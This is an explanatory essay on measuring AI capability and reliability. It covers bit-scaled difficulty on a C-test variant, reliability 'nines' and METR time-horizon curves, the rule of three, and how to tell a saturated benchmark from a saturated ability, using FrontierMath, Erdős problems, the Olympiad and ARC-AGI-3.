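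Hernández-Orallo tries to solve the first two problems with a new version of the C-test, which he and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced in 1998. The test-taker sees the beginning of a sequence and has to give the next five terms, all correctly. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast Google model, writes the items, which then have to pass three checks:

1. The same model follows the rule several times to check that it always produces the same sequence.
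2. It suggests rival rules that fit the terms shown but continue differently. If a rival is nearly as simple as the intended rule, the item shows more terms, until no rival is close.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, sees the beginning of the sequence and a hint. If it continues the sequence correctly, the item is certified.

Of 151 sequences, 107 passed the first check, 71 the second and 51 the third. Qwen3-14B continued 15 of the 51 without a hint and needed one for the other 36, so a fairly weak model could certify items it hadn't solved by itself.

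An item's difficulty is the cost of the cheapest hint that works, plus a term for the length of the computation:

difficulty in bits = −log₂(probability of the hint) + log₂(tokens used)

Qwen3-14B assigns the probability to the hint's wording, given the terms shown. One sequence alternates between restaurant star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week, but shows only four of the five tastes. The hint "basic tastes" fails, but "5 basic tastes" works. Its wording contributes 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens of computation add 10.2 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,184), for a total of 41.8 bits. The idea comes from Leonid Levin's work in the 1970s on searching for solutions. If someone tried hints in order of probability, each extra bit would double the amount of searching.

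Twelve AI systems, from small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol, took the test. The rank correlation between an item's difficulty and the systems' average accuracy on it was −0.79, with a 95 percent interval from −0.87 to −0.67.

| Difficulty in bits | Items | Average accuracy, all twelve | Average accuracy, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
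| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

The correlation is strong, but much simpler measures do nearly as well. The cost of the hint alone correlates at −0.78, and the number of characters in the cheapest description of the whole sequence correlates at −0.70.

Hernández-Orallo defines a system's ability as the difficulty at which a fitted S-curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is about 160 bits. For the ten systems that also have a score on the Epoch index, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.76. This is decent evidence that the test measures something related to general capability, although the sample is small and some of the systems are much weaker than others.

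The curve for GPT-5.6 Sol falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified item is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls this range the "supra-intelligence window", but it holds only ten items, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 27 percent of its attempts at them. All twelve systems failed every attempt at five of the items, which lie between 192 and 303 bits. Two others, at 237 and 242 bits, were fairly easy for the six strongest systems. The descriptions of these two had to spell out lists, such as the colours of the rainbow, that Qwen3-14B couldn't supply by itself, so their high difficulty partly reflects gaps in that model's knowledge.

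No people took the test, so it doesn't show whether any of the systems are better than people. It does show that an examiner can mark problems that stronger systems can't yet solve. The answers are still open to dispute, because the intended continuation counts as correct only because its rule is simpler for Qwen3-14B than the rivals Gemini suggested. A more capable system might lose the mark for following a simpler rule that neither model considered. In the tastes sequence, many systems went back to the first taste after the four they were given, which isn't unreasonable. Another item's opening terms fit a nursery rhyme better than the intended rule.

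### Bits as a ratio scale

Hernández-Orallo argues that bits form a ratio scale, with a real zero and equal units. An item near zero needs no hint and almost no computation, and each bit doubles the search. If so, switching to another reference model should only change the unit, multiplying every ability by the same factor. He repeated the measurements with two other models in place of Qwen3-14B. The abilities of the twelve systems were almost proportional under all three models, with correlations of at least 0.985 and fitted lines that passed close to zero. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, the abilities were about 1.46 times as large.

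This is a better check than most ability scales have had, but the lines meet near zero partly because the data include two very weak systems with abilities near zero. Without those systems, the lines are still compatible with a shared zero, but with more uncertainty. The three reference models also learned from similar human text, so they may agree partly because the same things are familiar to all three. Each difficulty is only an upper bound, since a longer search might find a hint that lowers it, as it did for several items.

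The doubling also describes a search guided by the reference model, and the tested systems may search very differently. Such a search could take about 4 trillion tokens to solve the tastes sequence, which has a difficulty of 41.8 bits, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved it on all three attempts with a limit of 16,000 tokens. One more bit of difficulty therefore needn't double the work for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the test doesn't establish that a system with an ability of 160 bits is twice as capable as one with 80.

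## Further nines of reliability

A system with 99 percent accuracy fails once in 100 attempts, and one with 99.9 percent fails once in 1,000. Engineers call these levels two nines and three nines, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. The two systems' scores are less than a percentage point apart, but their success rates can differ greatly on a task with many steps where one wrong step ruins the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ.

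| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

Each extra nine therefore lets a system do about ten times as many steps with the same overall chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write this as a formula for the number of steps H that a system can complete with probability s:

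H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The task length H that a system has a 50 percent chance of finishing is 69 steps when its accuracy on each step is 99 percent, and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles H to 138 steps, and another quarter of a percentage point doubles it again. Progress on a test of single steps can therefore appear to be stalling while the length of task a system can finish keeps doubling.

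### Adding numbers for a thousand steps

The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same from step to step and that the system never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption on language models with a simple task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

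All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having every total correct so far fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. For a model with a steady accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the models were to make a mistake at turn 100. Much larger models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was clean, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

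In another experiment, models that reason before answering had to add up a long list of words in one turn. The researchers measured the longest list each model could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. The last column of the table gives the accuracy per step implied by this result, calculated with the formula.

| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
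| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

On a test of single additions, all four models would score near the ceiling, although GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. The implied accuracies are rough, because a model can add a list in groups instead of one number at a time. The models date from 2025, and any of them could have avoided these errors by writing a one-line program.

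### Ord's constant-failure-rate model

METR's time horizons raise the same question for realistic tasks: how much shorter does a task have to be for a system to succeed 99 percent of the time instead of 50? Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant risk like the one considered earlier: an AI system has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance. If h is the 50 percent horizon, or half-life, then

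P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

If the half-life is h, the horizon at success rate q is h × ln(q)/ln(0.5). The horizon is about a third of the half-life at 80 percent, a seventh at 90 percent and a 69th at 99 percent. Each further nine divides it by about ten.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, it predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. But people's success rates didn't fit. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4 percent chance on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20 percent. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human data may combine people of different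 ability.

Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit the constant-hazard model well either. Its 50 percent horizon is 289 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, but The Decoder reports METR's figure as 27 minutes. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted logistic curve, though, so the 27-minute figure partly reflects its choice of curve.

### Horizons at 99 percent

Gus Hamilton (2026) tried a third curve, the Weibull, which lets the risk of failure rise or fall during a task. It is Ord's curve with an extra exponent k:

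P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton got values below 1 for every AI system and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of constant risk in February 2026. But the Weibull and logistic curves fitted METR's data about equally well, each fitting better for seven language models.

Curves that agree in the middle can differ greatly near the top. The table extends three such curves for Claude Opus 4.5. The constant-rate curve uses only the 50 percent horizon, and the other two pass through both of METR's figures.

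| Required success rate | Constant rate | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

At 99 percent, the longest estimate is about 100 times the shortest. At 99.9 percent, the logistic and Weibull curves give times too short for anyone to read the instructions, so those figures can't describe real tasks. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports a larger disagreement between Hamilton's fitted curves, with the Weibull's 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic's. He calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

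Forecasts of the 99 percent horizon also depend on the choice of curve. If horizons double every four months and each curve keeps its shape, the 99 percent horizon would grow from its value for Opus 4.5 to one hour in about 15 months under the constant rate, three years under the logistic curve and three and a half years under the Weibull.

Even the 80 percent horizon may be imprecise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve than the logistic. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. The logistic curve for Opus 4.5 puts its success rate at 79 percent for 30-minute tasks and 95 percent for two-minute tasks. If the two lengths are almost equally difficult, those rates should be much closer together,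 and a few extra passes or failures could move the 80 percent horizon a long way.

Results on very easy tasks could show which curve is right, but METR has only 228 tasks. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent ones.

### Repeated runs of the same task

A success rate of 90 percent can mean that a system fails every task one time in ten, or that it always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the other. A measure called pass^k, the chance that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, separates these cases. For k = 8, it is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, in the first case and 90 percent in the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which credits the measure to Yao and colleagues (2024), treats this consistency as one part of reliability, along with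 whether a system copes with changed conditions and whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. The paper argues that researchers should measure these separately, because a more capable system isn't automatically more reliable.

AI systems are fairly consistent across repeated runs of METR's tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that all of a system's runs on a task had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that requiring four successes out of four makes the 50 percent horizon about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Under a logistic curve with a slope of 1, it would be 5.3 times shorter if every task of a given length were equally difficult. So a large part of the failure rate comes from particular tasks that a system nearly always fails.

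The flattening Hamilton observed in the overall curve may not mean that risk falls during a task, because mixing tasks with different constant risks, as in the earlier derivation of the Bradley-Terry rule, has the same effect. Zhao proves that no logistic or Weibull curve fitted to single runs can rule out a risk that rises during each task.

Repeated runs can help, because the agreement between them shows how much tasks differ. Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data found no reliable sign of falling risk in any system. In METR's original data, the five systems with the longest horizons showed signs of rising risk. The evidence was weaker in the newer data, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people on. The method also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, which can't be tested with METR's data. The apparent rise may only mean that difficulty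 for AI systems grows faster than the time people need.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Horizons at 80 percent appear to be much shorter on real work than benchmark scores suggest. *The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) uses data from AI companies to estimate an 80 percent horizon for research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure had already been raised to allow for faulty tools and for staff who gave the agents unclear or impossible tasks. Converting scores on the Epoch index into METR horizons gives roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

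Some of that gap comes from METR's choice of people to time. Naam notes that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers behind METR's task lengths. Correcting for a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap. The six to nine hours are also an extrapolation, since the 80 percent horizon on METR's chart is about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

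Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's warning about changes in the mix of tasks applies here too. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cites Naam's work as a reason to distrust extrapolations from such graphs. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the opposite view of the trend, but he was responding to METR's report on Anthropic, not Naam. That report is mostly about how fast benchmark scores are rising, so it doesn't establish how reliable the systems are at real work.

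### Mistakes on cleaned-up tests

Faulty answer keys make high reliability hard to measure. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) therefore cleaned up samples from 15 older tests that many researchers considered solved. They gave the questions to several language models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected the key or removed the question.

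On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they removed 26 of 300 questions and corrected the answer to one more. The average number of mistakes across 24 models fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so roughly half of the apparent mistakes came from flaws in the test. That share was 77 percent on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, but only 10 percent on a test of what pronouns refer to. Almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every test. Average error rates ranged from 0.75 percent for the best model, OpenAI's o1, to 11 percent for the worst.

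Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up its answer even when a division left no remainder, and did so in 20 percent of problems whose answer was a prime number. If questions like these make up 1 percent of a test, a model can score 99 percent and still fail nearly every time a user asks such a question.

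The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. However, the cleaned tests are too short to confirm very high reliability. Most of the models answered all 100 questions on one test correctly, but a model that gets 3 percent of such questions wrong would still get a perfect score about once in 20 tries.

### The cost of proving a low failure rate

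When a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, the lower bound on accuracy described earlier becomes an upper bound on its failure rate r. For large n, it is approximately

r ≤ 3/n, with 95 percent confidence

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Proving that a system has three nines takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, proving four takes 30,000, and proving five takes 300,000. A single failure raises the requirement for four nines to about 47,000 trials.

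A system needs to be much better than four nines to have a good chance of passing such a test. One that fails once in 10,000 attempts on average has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 30,000 attempts without a failure. For a 90 percent chance, it must fail no more than about once in 285,000 attempts.

The bound also assumes independent trials. Running each of 300 tasks 100 times gives 30,000 trials, but if a system either always solves a task or never does, those trials contain only as much information as 300 trials would. The rule then shows only that the system would fail at most 1 percent of similar tasks. Also, if the marking is wrong on one task in 1,000, a flawless system will appear to fail about 30 times in 30,000 trials.

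### Self-driving cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring their death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles. Since developers keep changing the software, the miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence of the new one's safety.

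Crashes that cause serious injury are more common than fatal ones, so they provide evidence sooner. Kusano and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis had driven without a human driver by January 2025. They reported that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar roads. This is good evidence that the cars were safer on those roads, although the researchers work for Waymo.

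It is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. By September 2025, Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles, over which human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths. Concluding that the cars also cause 85 percent fewer deaths requires assuming that deaths fall in proportion to serious injuries. That is plausible, but it would be wrong if the cars had a rare fault that only shows up in the worst crashes.

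### Checking, retrying and recovering

A system that can check its work may need few extra attempts to gain extra nines. Suppose a system succeeds on 90 percent of its attempts, its failures are independent and a perfect checker catches every one. With up to three attempts, it fails only one time in 1,000, and it needs about 1.1 attempts on average. Even a very unreliable system can be useful if checking takes little enough compute. A program that finds a correct proof in 1 percent of attempts has a 95 percent chance of finding one in about 300 attempts, and a proof checker can reject the failed attempts.

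For long tasks, the frequency of checks matters a great deal. A system with 99 percent accuracy per step that has to complete 1,000 steps, and is checked only at the end, needs about 23,000 attempts at the whole task on average. If it can check each step and repeat the ones that fail, it needs about 1,010 steps in total. Even if the check after each step misses one error in 100, the chance of getting all 1,000 steps right rises from 0.004 percent to about 90 percent.

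*agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a forum post that builds on Ord's half-life model, argues that the cost of a successful result grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of human work grows only linearly. A task five half-lives long succeeds once in 32 attempts, so a system that starts over after every failure does 160 half-lives of work per success. If someone can check the work after every half-life, each part needs two attempts on average, and the total falls to ten half-lives. The exponential growth therefore comes from having to restart the whole task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* points out that Ord's constant-rate model also leaves out a system's ability to recover from small errors.

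Retrying helps less when a system fails the same tasks every time. If it never solves 5 percent of its tasks, retrying can't raise its score above 95 percent. The agreement between runs on METR's tasks suggests that such repeated failures are common. Majority voting among several answers has the same weakness. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, models that used voting could handle only slightly longer lists. Telling models to check their own answers didn't fully stop old errors from causing new ones, and deleting the record of earlier turns worked better.

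The checker's mistakes also limit reliability. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time and the checker accepts 5 percent of its wrong answers. About one accepted answer in 180 will then be wrong, however many times the system retries. If the checker is a person, their time may cost more than the system saves.

Some mistakes can't be undone, so the checking has to happen before the action. A program can be run again after it fails a test, but a collision can't be reversed, and a bank may not be able to recover a payment that an agent sent to the wrong account.

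## Telling a saturated test from a saturated ability

When a score settles near 100 percent, the test may have run out of hard items, or the ability may have little room left to grow. Five checks can help to tell the two apart:

1. Audit the remaining failures. If most come from wrong answer keys or a faulty setup, the score has reached its real ceiling and can't rise further, whatever happens to ability. If they are real mistakes, the system can still improve even on this test.
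2. Give the tied systems harder items of the same kind. If their scores separate, the old test was saturated but the ability wasn't. If they stay tied, the systems may be equally good, or the new items may be too hard for all of them.
3. Give a system more thinking time or computing power. If it does better, it wasn't at its limit. If it doesn't, it may have reached the best possible result, or it may be unable to use the extra time.
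4. Look for a proven optimum, and measure how far the system is from it.
5. Compare correct solutions with each other. If some are shorter, cheaper or clearer than others, there is still something to improve after every answer is right.

Harder items, extra computing power and comparisons of correct solutions can each prove that ability has headroom. If they reveal none, that is only weak evidence of saturation, since the next set of items might separate the systems. Only a proven optimum can show that an ability is saturated, and only for the result the proof covers. The tour of the Korean bars, for example, has been proven shortest, but somebody could still find it with less computing time.

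### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number or a formula, that a program can check. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that by 22 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no model had solved.

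| Model | Score | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

Some of the early gains on FrontierMath Tier 4 were small. GPT-5 Pro beat its nearest rival by one problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the record was 19 percent before GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems, or 31 percent.

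The last step is hard to compare with the others because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 62 percent on the original test. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent may therefore have been closer to the ceiling than it looked. The corrected test had 41 private problems, and Astra's 97.6 percent corresponds to 40 of them.

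The results give no sign that OpenAI's models had learned FrontierMath's answers, although OpenAI funded the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 original private problems with their solutions. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 percent of the problems that OpenAI could see and 50 percent of those that Epoch AI held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25 and 55 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. Astra missed only one private problem in its scored run, so it missed at most one of those that OpenAI hadn't seen.

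### Open problems from Paul Erdős

The same model did far worse on harder mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose the most interesting and difficult for a new test of 68 conjectures, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). To solve one, a model has to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

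Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Tier 4 had therefore reached its ceiling while most of these harder problems were still unsolved.

The drop from 97.6 to 3 percent overstates the difference in mathematical difficulty, though. A Tier 4 problem requires only an answer that its author already knows, while the Erdős test requires a complete formal proof of something nobody has proved. Formalising an argument can be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

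Scores on the new test also began too close to zero to rank the models well, since two solutions against none is a small difference on 68 problems. There is better evidence that Astra's two successes weren't luck. In further attempts, which Epoch AI doesn't count towards the score, it solved one of the problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four.

More computing power also still helped in those further attempts. With larger budgets and repeated tries, Astra solved three more conjectures, and every successful attempt on them cost more than the $300 limit. But the returns were poor, since five solutions took over $220,000 of computing in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run that found two. Epoch AI also varied the setup between attempts, so these figures don't cleanly measure the effect of the extra spending.

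By 29 October, within three months of the set's selection, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, leaving 51 open, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Headlines on AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* page in early December also reported a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. That proof would be a far larger advance if mathematicians confirm it.

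Rankings can also change from one subject to another. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch index, 166 to 164. Astra scores a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but trails Fable 5.1 on the software version, 164 to 167. A full score on Tier 4 therefore shows little about how much room Astra has to improve as a programmer.

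### The 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported scoring 35 out of 42 points, and AI companies have claimed perfect scores on the 2026 problems.

A perfect score leaves no failures to examine, so a sceptic would have to recheck the proofs that received full marks. It matters who marked the proofs. In 2025, the Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while former medallists marked OpenAI's.

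The test also has only six problems. A system with a 61 percent chance of solving each one would get all six right about once in 20 tries, if its results were independent. Two systems that each score 42 points could therefore differ greatly in ability. Companies can also choose which results to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao said of AI mathematics in general, "Successes are announced and failures are not." They add that companies often leave out how many attempts they made and how much computing they used.

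The 42-point maximum limits the Olympiad score, not mathematical ability, and some students reach it too. Research problems such as those in the Erdős set are the obvious choice for a harder test, but they reward background knowledge that the Olympiad is designed not to require.

Full marks also hide differences between correct proofs. The Olympiad sometimes gives a special prize for an unusually elegant solution, as it did in 2005, but an elegant proof and a laborious one both earn seven points. The First Proof project tries to judge more of these differences. In its second round, the organisers gave four AI systems ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their research but never published. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them. They judged correctness, novelty, exposition and the accuracy of citations, and could ask for revisions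 as journal referees do. Seven of the ten problems had at least one submission that passed. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that such judgements are subjective and that referees have to repeat the work for every new system, but a test that checks only final answers can't assess the quality of a proof.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is. The test is meant to measure how quickly a system learns a new game, so the score depends on how many actions the system takes as well as on whether it finishes.

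ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public played the games before the test launched. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is 40 actions, a system that takes 80 is less efficient than the typical successful player, and one that takes 20 is more efficient.

The published results imply that the score has a cap at or near this human level. In one run, Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the baseline on average. If the score were the baseline number of actions divided by Astra's, it would have averaged more than 200 percent, but Astra scored 98.6 percent. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, so further savings on those levels would probably add little or nothing to the score. A score near 100 percent also doesn't show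 that Astra plays as efficiently as the best human players, because the baseline is a median.

ARC Prize published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. They came from two different harnesses, the programs that show the game to the model and carry out its moves. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

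| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness recovered 35.9 of the 37.3 missing points. Most of the shortfall on the Standard harness therefore arose because the model lost its earlier reasoning, not because it couldn't solve the puzzles. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points.

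ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, arguing that a future general AI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it decides to keep, and that a common interface allows fair comparisons between companies. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter seems more informative about how well Astra can learn a game, since human players also remember their earlier reasoning between moves.

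The choice of harness also affects the apparent speed of progress. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent, but many people then compared it with Astra's 99.9 percent from a different harness. OpenAI had already found that Sol did much better with preserved reasoning and condensed conversations (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

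More thinking mostly raised Astra's score on the Standard harness, though, oddly, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort. On the Provider Adapter, the scores show no steady trend above low effort. The cap on scores could explain this, so extra thinking may still have been improving Astra's play. The number of actions would be a better measure there, because it can keep falling after the score has stopped rising.

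Nobody has established how far the average number of actions could fall. The games follow fixed rules, so a program that knew them could in principle search for the shortest solution to each level, and no player could use fewer actions than that. But a newcomer also has to use actions to learn the rules, so the lowest average a newcomer could achieve is higher. The amount of computing needed can fall too. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort setting, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

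OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model has effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. The test is not yet saturated, because it still separates Astra from weaker models, but the next models to reach the cap will be much harder to rank.

### Predicting ability from correct solutions

Even when two systems both get full marks, any differences in the quality of their solutions might show which is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, tested this using transcripts, which record a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

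The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they were released. For each half-year, they treated an item as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They tried to predict each new model's ability on the remaining items using only transcripts in which it had solved saturated items correctly. The main experiment covered 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, on items from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

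The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model judged which of two transcripts showed more ability. The researchers converted these judgements into predictions of each new model's ability, using earlier models whose ability they had already measured. The mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. Squaring exaggerates this 5.3-fold reduction. In units of ability, the typical error fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.2 to 0.5.

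The baseline was also easy to beat, since it predicted that new models would be no better than the average old one. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been harder to beat. Still, pairwise judging did much better than the other methods. Methods that scored transcripts one at a time, or used statistics such as transcript length, had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none reliably beat the baseline across all four subjects. The advantage of pairwise judging was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

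Much of the useful information was in the reasoning, and hiding it raised the squared error in coding, cybersecurity and science by a factor of three to four. This could limit the method for commercial models, whose developers usually hide the reasoning. But in a separate coding test with all reasoning hidden, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

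The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025. With late-2024 models as its reference, it underestimated the mathematical ability of five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three other models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error only to 3.37, so the unfamiliar length and style of the transcripts can't fully explain it. Transcripts may therefore help rank models that resemble earlier ones, but they can miss a sudden advance, which is when evaluators most need a substitute for a saturated test.

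### The checks applied to five cases

None of the AI cases gives good evidence of a saturated ability. By contrast, checkers and a school test of short sums both have a known best result. A program that follows the proven checkers strategy can't do better than a draw against perfect play, and a pupil who gets every sum right can't give better answers. The program and the pupil could still improve in other ways.

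| Case | Audit of failures | Harder items | More thinking or computing | Proven optimum | Differences between correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Errors in the test explained some; at least one model has now solved each problem | The Erdős set shows much headroom but barely separates the models | Helps on the Erdős set | Only the maximum score | Costs differ, and so can the quality of proofs |
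| ARC-AGI-3 | Most of Astra's missing points came from the Standard harness | Future versions could supply them | Mostly helps on the Standard harness; no clear effect on the Provider Adapter score | Unknown for a player new to the games | Numbers of actions and tokens differ |
| 2026 Olympiad | No failures if the claims are right; the proofs need checking instead | Research problems are much harder | Can't raise a perfect score | Only the maximum of 42 points | Elegance differs |
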